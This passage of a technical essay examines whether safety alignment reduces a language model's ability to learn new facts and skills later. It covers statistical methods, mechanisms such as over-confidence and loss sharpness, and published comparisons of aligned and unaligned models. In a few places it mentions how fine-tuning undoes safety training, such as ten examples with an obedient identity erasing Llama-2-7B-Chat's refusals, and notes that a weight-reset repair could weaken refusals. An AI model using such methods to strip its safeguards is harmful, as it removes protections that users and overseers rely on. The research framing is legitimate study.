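The formula treats the models as if each had answered its own random set of questions, when in fact they answered the same ones. A paired analysis uses this. Suppose both models are right on 112 questions and wrong on 48, only the control is right on 32, and only the safety-tuned model is right on 8. The gap is still (32 − 8) ÷ 200, or 12 points, but its margin is now:

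1.96 × √{[(32 + 8)/200 − 0.12²] / 200} = 0.06

Pairing the results by question narrows the interval to 12 ± 6 points without further testing. The models tend to miss the same questions, and pairing removes that shared difficulty from the comparison.

Several questions about one fact shouldn't count as separate evidence. If the experimenter asks about 200 facts in four wordings each, the 800 answers still cover only 200 facts. Miller found that the standard error on MGSM, a mathematics test that repeats the same questions in many languages, was 1.9 times as large when the calculation grouped the versions of each question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions rather than individual wordings.

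A learning curve can also look more convincing than it is. If the 200 facts happen to suit the control, its curve will be higher at every step, so four gaps in the same direction are not four independent confirmations. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) notes that any curve that reuses the same questions shows the noise between checkpoints but not the noise from the choice of questions. In one of the paper's examples, averaging each model's answers over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference in a paired comparison from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Averaging would help here too, but averaging over a long stretch would make the difference in learning speed harder to see.

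#### Repeating the training

None of these intervals accounts for the chance that a training run went badly. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained the same model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The usual margin for this 1,000-question test was ±3.4 points, so a reader who saw only the first two runs might have attributed the 7.5-point gap to a better training recipe. In the low-scoring run, the model also failed to put its answer on the requested final line 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 percent in the other runs.

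They estimate the number of runs needed for each model as:

runs ≈ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ ÷ Δ]²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the gap that the experimenter wants to detect. The constants give a 90 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. With their σ of 4.4 points, detecting a 12-point gap takes about 3 runs per model, and detecting a 3-point gap takes about 45. New facts may give a different σ, and an estimate from three runs is rough, so the experimenter should treat 3 as a minimum. The experimenter also can't rely on one good seed, because *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* compared five seeds, including the popular 42, and found none that was consistently best.

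Suppose the experimenter repeats the procedure five times, including the safety alignment and the neutral training, and gets gaps of 15, 4, 12, 20 and 9 points at step 200. The average is 12. With five values, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78, and the interval is 12 ± 7.5 points. This interval is better evidence about safety alignment than the narrower paired interval, which describes just one safety-tuned model.

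The experimenter can also check the analysis with a null test, by making two neutral controls with different seeds and running the full analysis on them as though one had received safety alignment. If the analysis keeps finding a cost, its intervals are too narrow.

### Refusals among the wrong answers

At step 200 the safety-tuned model has 80 wrong answers. Suppose 14 of them are refusals, while the control never refuses. The experimenter might exclude the refusals, reasoning that a refusal doesn't show what the model learned. That leaves 120 correct answers out of 186, or 64.5 percent, and the gap to the control falls from 12 percentage points to 7.5.

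This correction assumes that the model would have answered about nine of the 14 refused questions correctly, the same proportion as for the questions it did answer. But it may refuse mainly the questions it would have got wrong. The corrected score could be anywhere from 60 percent, if it would have got none of the 14 right, to 67 percent (134 out of 200), if it would have got them all right. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 12 points.

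The bias can be much larger when a model declines often. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 mini factual questions on mostly obscure subjects. It answered 97 percent of them, and 53.3 percent of its answers were wrong. When the prompt asked it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 29 percent, and 22.0 percent of those answers were wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 47 to 78 percent with no change to its weights, but it also withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. These abstentions came from uncertainty rather than safety training, but dropping refusals from the accuracy calculation creates the same problem.

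Zong and colleagues accounted for withheld answers by asking for a best guess after every abstention. Suppose the safety-tuned model gets 4 of its 14 refused questions right when asked to guess. Its score rises to 124 out of 200, or 62 percent, and the gap shrinks from 12 points to 10, so withheld answers explain 2 points of the original gap.

A model that refuses on safety grounds may refuse again, so the experimenter should also measure the probability it assigns to the correct answer for all 200 questions. This needs no reply from the model and avoids the all-or-nothing scores of greedy decoding. Miller recommends scoring probabilities where possible and advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one of his true-or-false examples, lowering the temperature triples the variance that remains.

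The raw probability can still mislead. If a model gives a 90 percent probability to refusing, all possible answers have to share the remaining 10 percent, and the correct one will look improbable even if the model has learned it. Comparing the correct answer with plausible wrong ones solves this, because the refusal lowers them all together. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact in this way:

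knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

Suppose the question is who designed the Tannick Bridge, and the correct answer is Ilse Korvany. The safety-tuned model gives Korvany a probability of 0.06 and three other designers from the training documents 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The model will refuse to answer, but its knowledge score is 1 because the correct name is more probable than all three wrong ones. The wrong names should come from the training documents, because otherwise a model could score 1 just by giving higher probabilities to names it had seen in training.

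The number of refusals also depends on how the safety data are written. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), training on safety responses that give only the reason for declining, without an explicit refusal, made models more willing to answer harmless prompts that look harmful, with no consistent loss of safety on jailbreak tests. If refusals account for much of the plasticity cost, the experimenter can repeat the alignment with such responses and see whether the cost falls.

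### Chat questions and plain-text questions

Suppose the scores in the example come from chat questions. The experimenter then tests the same weights on the same questions, rewritten as plain text to complete, such as "The designer of the Tannick Bridge is". At step 200 the control scores 74 percent and the safety-tuned model scores 71. The gap shrinks from 12 points in chat to 3 in plain text, so the safety-tuned model has learned nearly as many facts but has trouble producing them in chat. If the gap were 12 points in both formats, the question format would not explain it.

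Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, ran this check on already released models. They asked for the areas of 100 places and counted an answer as correct if it was within 5 percent. They tested each base model with text completion and its instruction-tuned version with both completion and chat. Each score is based on the most frequent answer among repeated samples, using the best of several wordings.

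| Model family | Base, completion | Tuned, completion | Tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 88% | 58% | 59% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 72% | 32% | 37% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 72% | 64% | 64% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 66% | 63% |

Switching the tuned models from chat to completion format did little to restore recall, and it made recall worse in the smaller Gemma 3 model. The format mattered much more in the earlier experiment, where a model recalled far fewer new facts in chat than in its training layout. Because the effect varies, an experimenter has to measure it in the models being tested.

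Khalil and Mourad also counted how often the correct answer appeared in at least one sample. This "ceiling" fell from 95 percent in the base version of the larger Gemma 3 model to 69 percent in the tuned one, but for Mistral Nemo it fell from 90 to 87 percent. The tuned Mistral model could still produce most of the correct answers but did so less often, while the tuned Gemma 3 model had almost stopped producing some of them.

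The study is weak evidence about plasticity because instruction tuning covers much more than safety, and the questions tested old knowledge, with no later training. The result therefore resembles an alignment tax. The scores are also slightly inflated, since the researchers chose each model's best wording using the same 100 questions they scored it on. The study is useful here for its method, which changes how the questions are asked while keeping the weights fixed, and looks beyond the single most likely answer.

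### Facts that a model has stored but does not produce

Khalil and Mourad describe the tuned Gemma model in one place as having forgotten facts, and in another say only that the facts became extremely rare in its output. The second conclusion is safer because they drew only 8 to 12 samples for each wording, and Gekhman and colleagues found that even 1,000 can miss a fact. For 9 percent of 1,700 questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct, but a classifier using the model's internal states ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. Knowledge measured from a model's internal states was 57 percent higher than knowledge measured from its outputs for a Gemma model, but only 14 percent higher for a Llama model.

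Large models also fail to recall facts they encode. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95 to 98 percent of the facts it tested, and that failures of recall cause more than 70 percent of GPT-5.2's errors. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make such facts easier to recall without adding new knowledge. These facts come from pretraining, where they may have appeared many times in many forms, so a fact taught over a few hundred steps may behave differently.

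The most useful experiment for a plasticity test is in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of them and taught it to answer questions about the same people. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

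To test whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout this training, briefly retrained each on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining contained none of the tested answers, so a model that had lost them would have scored close to zero. The checkpoints from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100 percent, and the one from the end of training scored 96 percent. The model had kept the facts but had stopped applying them to the old questions, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting.

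They found a similar pattern in safety behaviour. Ten examples that gave Llama-2-7B-Chat a new, obedient identity cut its safety score from 100 percent to zero, and ten refusals brought it back to about 99. This is less conclusive than the experiment with invented people, because ten examples may be enough to teach a behaviour as simple as refusing again from scratch, whereas training on one person's birthday can't teach the model another's.

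An experimenter can adapt the recovery test to the 200 new facts. At step 200, the experimenter briefly trains all three models to answer questions about 100 of the facts, chosen at random, and then tests them on the other 100. If the control scores 80 percent and the safety-tuned model 79, the safety-tuned model had stored the facts and mainly needed practice in answering. If the scores are 80 and 68, the result is ambiguous, because a less plastic model may also learn less from the recovery training.

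A test without training can help settle that case. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies the first token of the correct answer and lets the model write the rest. It compares the result with what the model writes after incorrect first tokens of the same answer type and prior probability. When the answer is an invented name, this cue can give away too much. If Ilse Korvany is the only Ilse in the training documents, any model that has memorised her name can complete it without knowing who designed the bridge. The experimenter should therefore give several invented people the same first name, so that the cue alone doesn't identify the answer.

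## How earlier training can make later learning harder

The case that safety alignment reduces plasticity rests on an analogy with long training, which can leave a model with weights that adapt poorly to new data. Safety alignment is further training, often on a narrow range of requests and refusals, so it may have the same effect. Several experiments support the claim about long training, and researchers have proposed changes inside the model that could explain it. The evidence that safety alignment also reduces plasticity is much weaker.

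### Over-confident outputs

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

The entropy sum covers all tokens. If a model gives one token a probability of 95.5 percent and another 4.5 percent, the entropy is about 0.18. If the split is 99.6 and 0.4 percent, the entropy is about 0.03. Repeated training on the same examples moves probability towards the tokens in those examples, so entropy falls.

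Low entropy directly hinders reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own answers. In the mathematics experiments of Liu and colleagues, the model wrote eight answers to each problem, and training favoured the answers that scored better than the rest of the group. If all eight answers are alike, none scores better than the rest, so training has none to favour. If a better solution begins with a token that has a probability of 10 percent, the chance that at least one of eight answers begins with it is 57 percent. If over-confidence has cut the token's probability to 0.1 percent, that chance falls to 0.8 percent.

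Supervised training avoids this problem because the data supply the correct token. The gradient on that token's raw score is p − 1, where p is the token's probability, so it is largest in magnitude when the model finds the token improbable. However, a less probable token also needs a larger total change. Raising a token's probability to 50 percent requires increasing its log odds by 2.2 if it starts at 10 percent, and by 6.9 if it starts at 0.1 percent. Over-confidence should therefore impair later reinforcement learning more than it impairs performance on a test that teaches new facts through examples.

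Liu and colleagues fine-tuned EvoLM-4B on 100,000 mathematics examples. They saved the model after 2 epochs and again after 32, then ran the same reinforcement learning from each checkpoint. The data order and learning rate were the same, so the checkpoints differed only in the length of training. The scores in this table combine five mathematics tests and three tests of other subjects.

| | After 2 epochs | After 32 epochs |
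|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Average token entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| Score before reinforcement learning | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Score after reinforcement learning | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Gain | 7.9 points | 4.9 points |

The longer-trained model started slightly ahead and finished behind, so having less room to improve doesn't fully explain its smaller gain. In a second experiment, with Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks, the damage was smaller and less consistent. After reinforcement learning, the longer-trained model scored lower than the moderately trained one on retail tasks (70.3 percent versus 78.3 percent) but higher on airline tasks (19.9 percent versus 16.1 percent).

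The over-trained mathematics model also had larger gradients during reinforcement learning, but its weights moved less. The optimiser rescaled the gradients and the training program capped their size, so a larger gradient did not necessarily produce a larger step. In a plasticity test, gradient size alone is therefore a poor sign of how well a model is learning.

#### A repair by fusion and reset

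Liu and colleagues also tried to restore the lost plasticity before reinforcement learning began. Their method, Rejuvenation, first mixes the over-trained weights with those of the base model:

fused weights = α × over-trained weights + (1 − α) × base weights

With α = 0.5, every weight moves halfway back. The second step identifies the positions in sample answers where over-training changed the entropy most. The method then estimates how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the correct token at each position, and returns the top 1 percent of neurons to their base values.

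The repair lowered the score before reinforcement learning from 10.0 to 5.4 percent but raised the score afterwards from 14.9 to 17.5 percent. Fusion alone brought the final score to 17.0, so most of the benefit came from this simpler step. The 12.1-point gain during reinforcement learning exaggerates the recovery because the repaired model started so low. Its final score was only half a point above that of the model trained for 2 epochs, and a different random seed could easily produce a difference that small. Resetting the top 4 percent of neurons instead of the top 1 percent reduced the final score to 15.6.

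Using this repair on a safety-tuned model could weaken its refusals. Fusion would move the weights halfway back to a checkpoint that had not yet learned to refuse. If the model is most confident about the opening words of its refusals, the reset would also remove the neurons' contribution to those words. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and a developer who tried it would have to measure safety again.

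### Sharp regions of the loss

The loss is sharp where a small change to the weights raises it steeply. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction rises by roughly ½ × h × distance², where h is the curvature and distance is measured from the minimum. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies that distance by 1 − ηh. When ηh is above 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than before, so training becomes unstable.

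The direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate for all the others. Suppose learning new facts requires movement along a direction with a curvature of 1, while the highest curvature is 10. At a learning rate of 1/10, the model covers half the required distance in about 7 steps. If earlier training has raised the highest curvature to 100, the learning rate has to drop to 1/100 to keep training equally stable, and the same progress takes 69 steps. Optimisers such as Adam reduce this problem but don't remove it. Some defences against harmful fine-tuning try to create the same difficulty for harmful data.

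An experimenter can measure sharpness by estimating the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. A simpler method is to add random noise to the weights and see how much the loss rises. Liu and colleagues say that over-trained models lie in sharp regions, but they infer this indirectly from large weight shifts and the behaviour of the gradients.

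Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added the same amount of noise to each model's parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise harmed its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Past a certain amount of pretraining, this growing sensitivity outweighed the benefit of the extra data.

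Their mathematical analysis explains how that can happen. They study a simple two-layer network that learns the features of its data one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. In the idealised case, learning one more feature of size σ changes the expected loss after noise by:

σ × (2dγ² − σ)

Here d is the number of dimensions and γ is the size of the noise. If 2dγ² is 0.1, a feature of size 0.5 changes the loss by 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.2, an improvement. A feature of size 0.05 changes it by 0.05 × (0.1 − 0.05) = +0.0025, so the loss gets slightly worse. The small feature helps the network a little without noise, but it also adds a direction in which noise can do damage, and the damage outweighs the help.

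The effect also appeared in a real model, OLMo-1B. Springer and colleagues took public checkpoints from after 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining and fine-tuned both on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. The later checkpoint was better before fine-tuning, but afterward it scored up to 3 percent lower than the earlier one on AlpacaEval, which tests general answer quality, and about 2 percent lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its results were at the level of a checkpoint trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens, even though the researchers had tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint.

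Part of this evidence concerns forgetting. When the researchers fine-tuned the same checkpoints to handle images, more pretraining kept improving scores on the image tasks, but some older abilities got worse. Such a model is harder to fine-tune without side effects, but it still learns the new material well. The AlpacaEval result is better evidence of lost plasticity because AlpacaEval tests what the later training taught. The researchers found no such decline in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

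### Inactive units and growing weights

A unit in a neural network computes a number, its activation, and passes it on through its outgoing weights. The gradient on each outgoing weight is the activation multiplied by an error signal, so if the activation is 0.01 instead of 1, the weight receives a hundredth of the gradient. The usual activation functions are also almost flat for strongly negative inputs, so the weights leading into the unit may hardly change either. A unit in this state contributes little to the network's output and is unlikely to recover.

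Growing weights also slow learning through normalisation, which many layers use to rescale their signals to a standard size. If a normalisation step comes directly after a set of weights, doubling those weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. Relative to their size, the weights then change only a quarter as much in an ordinary gradient step. With Adam, whose steps barely depend on the size of the gradient, the relative change falls by half.

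*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* counted a unit as dormant if its average absolute activation was at most 1 percent of its layer's average. It also recorded the average absolute value of the weights outside the embedding layers.

In the study, researchers trained eight models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters outside the embeddings, on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn. The models trained on 5 billion tokens of each language, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. At the end of each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of each model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded the area under its loss curve. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was always new to the model being tested. They also reset the optimiser before each language, which suggests that any damage came from the weights.

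In most of the models, earlier training first made Vietnamese easier to learn, and only later harder. The turning point came after 6 language blocks, or 30 billion tokens, in the smallest model and after 118 blocks, or 590 billion tokens, in the largest. The fitted rule is:

blocks before the turning point = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × parameters^0.8269

Doubling a model's size delays the turning point by about 77 percent. The rule predicts a turning point at 1.8 trillion tokens for a one-billion-parameter model and at about 9 trillion for a seven-billion-parameter one, which is compatible with what Springer and colleagues saw in the two OLMo models. But the rule extrapolates from eight much smaller models, and the researchers describe the effect as relatively small. They had to leave some languages out of the detailed measurements because differences in how much each language helped with Vietnamese could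 hide the effect.

Neither internal measure reliably tracked the loss of plasticity:

- In the 53-million-parameter model, average weight size rose during the first seven cycles, while the model was getting better at learning Vietnamese.
- In the 106-million-parameter model, average weight size fell between cycles 8 and 20, while learning got worse.
- More than 95 percent of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model became dormant. The 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity, but its share of dormant units did not rise after the fifth cycle.

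The study also measured attention entropy, which shows whether a model attends to many earlier tokens or only a few. As the models lost plasticity, attention heads that focused on very few tokens became more common in one model and less common in another. An experimenter can record these figures to look for causes, but a safety-tuned model with normal values could still have lost plasticity.

Experiments with weight decay give stronger evidence that the state of the weights matters, because the researchers varied weight decay deliberately. In all four groups of models that Han and colleagues pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, a pretraining weight decay of 1.0, ten times the usual default, led to the best scores on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. This advantage remained when they varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay of the fine-tuning in a sweep of 216 fine-tuned models.

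The reason weight decay helped is less clear. Stronger weight decay made the weights smaller, made sentiment and topic easier to read from the model's internal states, and narrowed the gap between the loss on training text and on unseen text. It also reduced the rank of some attention matrices, meaning that fewer independent directions accounted for most of what those matrices did. Han and colleagues warn that these explanations are correlational, because the researchers could not change one property while holding the others fixed.

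For their safety-tuning task, they fine-tuned each pretrained model on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 300, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety examples, then scored the harmfulness of its answers to 100 malicious requests. They again report better results from models pretrained with more than the default weight decay. In a plasticity test, by contrast, the safety training comes before the learning being measured.

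### From long training to safety alignment

The amounts of training in these experiments are far larger than a typical research-scale safety stage.

| Study | Earlier training |
|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | 700 billion extra tokens of pretraining, from 2.3 to 3 trillion |
| *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* | 30 to 590 billion tokens before learning began to get worse |
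| Liu and colleagues, over-trained model | 32 passes over 100,000 examples, or 3.2 million presentations |
| Liu and colleagues, moderately trained model | 2 passes over 100,000 examples, or 200,000 presentations |
| Han and colleagues, largest safety-tuning mix | 3 passes over 22,000 examples, or 66,000 presentations |

The whole run on that last mix would come to about 135 million tokens even if every example filled the 2,048-token limit. The extra pretraining in the OLMo-1B comparison was more than 5,000 times as long. The mix also had a third as many presentations as Liu and colleagues' *moderate* condition, which they treated as the healthy one. Rejuvenation raised the moderate model's final score from 17.0 to 17.6 percent, and they suggest that even moderate training causes some rigidity, but the model's mathematics scores fell slightly. Commercial developers may run much longer safety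 stages, which would be closer in length to the training in these studies.

Safety training uses less data than pretraining, but the data are usually narrower, which might make later learning harder despite the smaller amount. Many refusals begin with almost the same words, so a few thousand examples can repeat one opening thousands of times. But none of the four studies varied how narrow the data were while holding the amount fixed. Liu and colleagues varied only the length of training. The multilingual study comes closest. It also trained three small models on all eight languages mixed together, and they lost plasticity too, though the largest lost it more slowly than when trained on one language at a time. That model became worse at learning Vietnamese than at the first test after 475 billion tokens of mixed data, compared with about 320 billion tokens of one language at a time. The evidence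 that long training harms later learning is therefore much better than the evidence that narrow training does.

Some safety training also uses a different objective. Supervised safety training uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so the mechanisms could carry over. Preference-based methods, which learn from comparisons instead of imitation, commonly penalise the model for moving its output probabilities too far from their starting point. None of the four studies used preference-based training as the earlier stage.

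Over-confidence seems the most likely of the proposed mechanisms to arise in a short safety stage, because a model can become almost certain of a stock opening long before its weights have changed much. If the effect is limited to those openings, it could make new formats harder to learn, as in the "zorv" example, without affecting the learning of new facts. An experimenter can check this by comparing the safety-tuned model's entropy on harmless requests with the neutral control's, separately for the first few tokens of an answer and for the rest.

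However, a narrow distribution doesn't always make a model rigid. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a formula for how a model's alignment changes during later fine-tuning. In its analysis, a narrower distribution strengthens the force that reverses earlier alignment. An over-confident safety-tuned model might therefore return quickly to its old behaviour but change slowly in other directions. The paper does not test whether the model learns new material.

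Sharpness is also plausible, since one steep direction is enough to limit the learning rate, but none of these studies shows that a short safety stage creates such a direction. Widespread dormant units and much larger weights are less likely, because in the multilingual study they developed over tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, whereas fine-tuning here is brief and uses small learning rates.

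### Could so small a change matter?

A sceptic can argue that brief safety training, especially with LoRA, barely changes the model. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent of the 16.8 million in the original matrix. If the other properties of the weights don't change, the model should learn later tasks nearly as well as it would have without safety training.

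*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the singular values of weight matrices, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, scaled the singular values within each matrix by nearly the same factor, and several kinds of post-training had equivalent effects. Uniform scaling preserves the balance between directions, so it would not reduce a matrix's rank. But the study links the scaling to a change in temperature, which makes outputs more or less confident, and it found coordinated rotations of the directions. These orderly changes could still affect how the weights respond to new data.

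The number of trained parameters says little about the size of the change either. LoRA restricts an update to a few directions, but the update can be large in those directions. In the curvature example, raising the curvature in a single direction made learning the new facts ten times slower. An experimenter can measure the size of the update for each matrix directly:

relative change = ‖weights after alignment − weights before‖ ÷ ‖weights before‖

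The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A small relative change would make the sceptic's reply more plausible but could not prove it, because this measure counts changes in harmless and harmful directions equally.

Measuring plasticity loss directly would settle the question. The measurements should cover brief and long safety updates, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, each compared with its own neutral control. If the whole confidence interval for brief LoRA alignment lies below a limit set in advance, such as 2 percentage points, the sceptic is right about that method, even if long full fine-tuning causes a large loss. If the whole interval lies above the limit, the update was large enough to matter, however little the weights changed.

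## What comparisons of aligned and unaligned models show

No published study appears to have made that measurement for safety alignment. But several have taken models with different post-training and trained them further in the same way, and some of these studies come much closer than others to isolating the effect of safety alignment.

### Varying the amount of safety data

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* comes closest to a controlled test, although its subject is how safety training breaks down. The researchers built their own chat models because developers rarely publish their alignment recipes. They trained the Llama-2-7B base model on 52,000 conversations from UltraChat, a general instruction dataset, and mixed in 0, 1,000, 5,000 or 7,774 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. The answers to these prompts came from Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's safety-tuned version,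 which typically refused. The share of unsafe answers fell from 63.33 percent without this safety data to 3.33 percent with all of it.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on two harmless datasets. SAMSum contains about 16,000 messenger-style chats with summaries, and they scored the models' summaries with ROUGE-1 against 819 reference summaries. Alpaca contains general instructions, and they scored the models trained on it with MT-Bench, where GPT-3.5 rated answers from 1 to 10. They repeated the experiment with a larger Llama model and two Gemma models.

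| Later task and model | No safety data | 1,000 examples | 5,000 examples | 7,774 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum, Llama-2-7B | 40.21 | 50.30 | 51.16 | 51.02 |
| SAMSum, Llama-2-13B | 50.74 | 58.51 | 52.79 | 52.26 |
| SAMSum, Gemma-2-2B | 50.35 | 49.60 | 49.81 | 51.98 |
| SAMSum, Gemma-2-9B | 49.52 | 49.46 | 49.68 | 50.82 |
| Alpaca, Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 6.31 | 6.04 | 5.96 |
| Alpaca, Llama-2-13B | 5.75 | 6.33 | 6.34 | 6.36 |
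| Alpaca, Gemma-2-2B | 5.66 | 5.45 | 5.30 | 5.64 |
| Alpaca, Gemma-2-9B | 5.45 | 5.23 | 5.11 | 5.35 |

The scores do not fall consistently as the amount of safety data rises. On SAMSum, all four models scored higher with the full set of 7,774 safety examples than with none, although Llama-2-13B got worse between 1,000 and 7,774. On Alpaca, the two Gemma models lost up to 0.36 points with 1,000 or 5,000 examples but recovered most of the loss with 7,774. If safety data were causing the loss, it should have been largest with the full set.

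The SAMSum gain was between 1.3 and 1.6 points in three of the models, but 10.8 points in Llama-2-7B. Chance variation in the later training is unlikely to explain that difference. The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama-2-7B model built without safety data using two methods that add safety examples at this later stage, and it again scored about 40 both times. However, all three runs started from the same model, so a mistake in building it would have affected all of them.

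The Alpaca scores are a poor measure of learning because training on Alpaca lowered every model's MT-Bench score. Llama-2-7B's score fell from 6.93 to 5.75 without safety data and from 6.68 to 5.96 with the full safety set. A higher score after this training may mean only that a model lost less of what it could already do. The choice of safety examples also mattered. The table uses random samples of 1,000 and 5,000 examples, but other sets were chosen to be especially similar or dissimilar to the later task. Three Llama-2-7B models, each given 5,000 safety examples, scored between 6.04 and 6.89 on MT-Bench after Alpaca, a wider range than the table's entire Llama-2-7B row.

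SAMSum is the better test because its score measures the skill that the later training taught. But the paper gives no SAMSum scores from before that training, so we can't tell how much each model gained.

The amount of training also varied. Training ran for three epochs in batches of 32 examples, which comes to about 4,900 steps on UltraChat alone and 5,600 with the full safety set. No control run added the same amount of neutral data, so the extra 15 percent of training could have exaggerated or hidden any harm from the safety content.

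Even the full safety set made up only 13 percent of the mix. A separate final stage of only safety examples might give a different result. But mixing safety data into general instruction training looks unlikely to cause a large, lasting drop in performance on a task like summarisation.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models are easier to find. In some, the instruction-tuned model does better, usually for reasons that have little to do with safety.

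In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on either short solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems or long ones that included doubts and second attempts. Small models often learned more from the short solutions. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct averaged 34.2 on five mathematics tests after training on short solutions, but 27.0 after training on long ones. The 32-billion-parameter version did better with long solutions, scoring 73.0 compared with 59.3 for short ones.

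Li and colleagues call the difference between the two scores a learnability gap. They found that small base models generally had a larger gap than instruction-tuned ones, and concluded that long reasoning is harder for base models to learn from. This suggests that instruction tuning can help later learning, but the gap does not measure plasticity. Suppose a base model scores 40 after training on short solutions and 30 after long ones, while an instruction-tuned model scores 24 and 20. The instruction-tuned model has a smaller gap but scores lower after both kinds of training.

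Knowledge of the subject may also explain part of the result. A small model that specialised in mathematics had a smaller gap than a general model of the same size. If instruction tuning included mathematics, it could also have reduced the gap.

Before continuing to pretrain an existing model on 5 trillion tokens, about half of them scientific, Shanghai AI Laboratory had to decide whether to start from a base model or an instruction-tuned one. *Intern-S1* (2025) reports that the lab's researchers first compared the two options using a small model. They fine-tuned each version both directly and after continued pretraining, and found that the instruction-tuned version had an advantage only in coding. They suggest that its earlier post-training had taught it new coding skills, while in other subjects it had mostly brought out abilities the base model already had.

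They also checked whether instruction tuning had made the model over-confident, which could hinder reinforcement learning. On mathematics prompts, average entropy was 0.15 for a model trained from the instruction-tuned version and 0.19 for one trained from the base version. Only the first had also gone through continued pretraining, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference. The researchers expected that adjusting the training settings could make up for the difference. Entropy had fallen much further, to 0.024, in the over-trained mathematics model described earlier, although the prompts were different.

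Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the clearest claim that instruction tuning speeds up later learning. In *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering*, they trained base and instruction-tuned versions of three models to infer what a user wanted before answering questions such as whether to leave a job. They report that the instruction-tuned versions began with higher rewards, levelled off sooner and generally finished slightly ahead.

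The final scores don't support the last part of that claim. On a scale from 0 to 1, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.4565 and the instruction-tuned version 0.4497. For Mistral-Small-24B, the base version scored 0.6065 and the instruction-tuned version 0.5950. For Gemma3-12B, the instruction-tuned version scored 0.5789, while the base version's score appears as 0.5753 in one of the paper's tables and 0.5853 in two others. The differences are small, and the base version scored higher for at least two of the three models.

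The instruction-tuned versions may still have learned faster. The task required separate tags around the model's reasoning, its prediction of the user's intent and its answer. A model already trained to follow instructions would probably learn this layout sooner, which would shorten training but would not show that its weights had become easier to train on unfamiliar material.

### Does the code study measure reduced plasticity?

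Sivapiran and Uddin reach the opposite conclusion about instruction tuning. They trained base and instruction-tuned versions of five models to prefer better code. The instruction-tuned models had smaller percentage improvements. They treat this as confirmation of the reduced plasticity they had assumed from the start, but the base models started much lower, which inflates their percentage improvements.

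The table gives their code-quality scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after DPO.

| Model | Base before | Base after | Gain | Instruct before | Instruct after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 5.42 | 6.53 | 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.27 | 1.42 | 0.15 | 7.59 | 7.58 | −0.01 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −0.16 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.19 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 3.35 | 3.32 | −0.03 |
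| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 1.15 | 1.36 | 0.21 | 6.19 | 6.20 | 0.01 |

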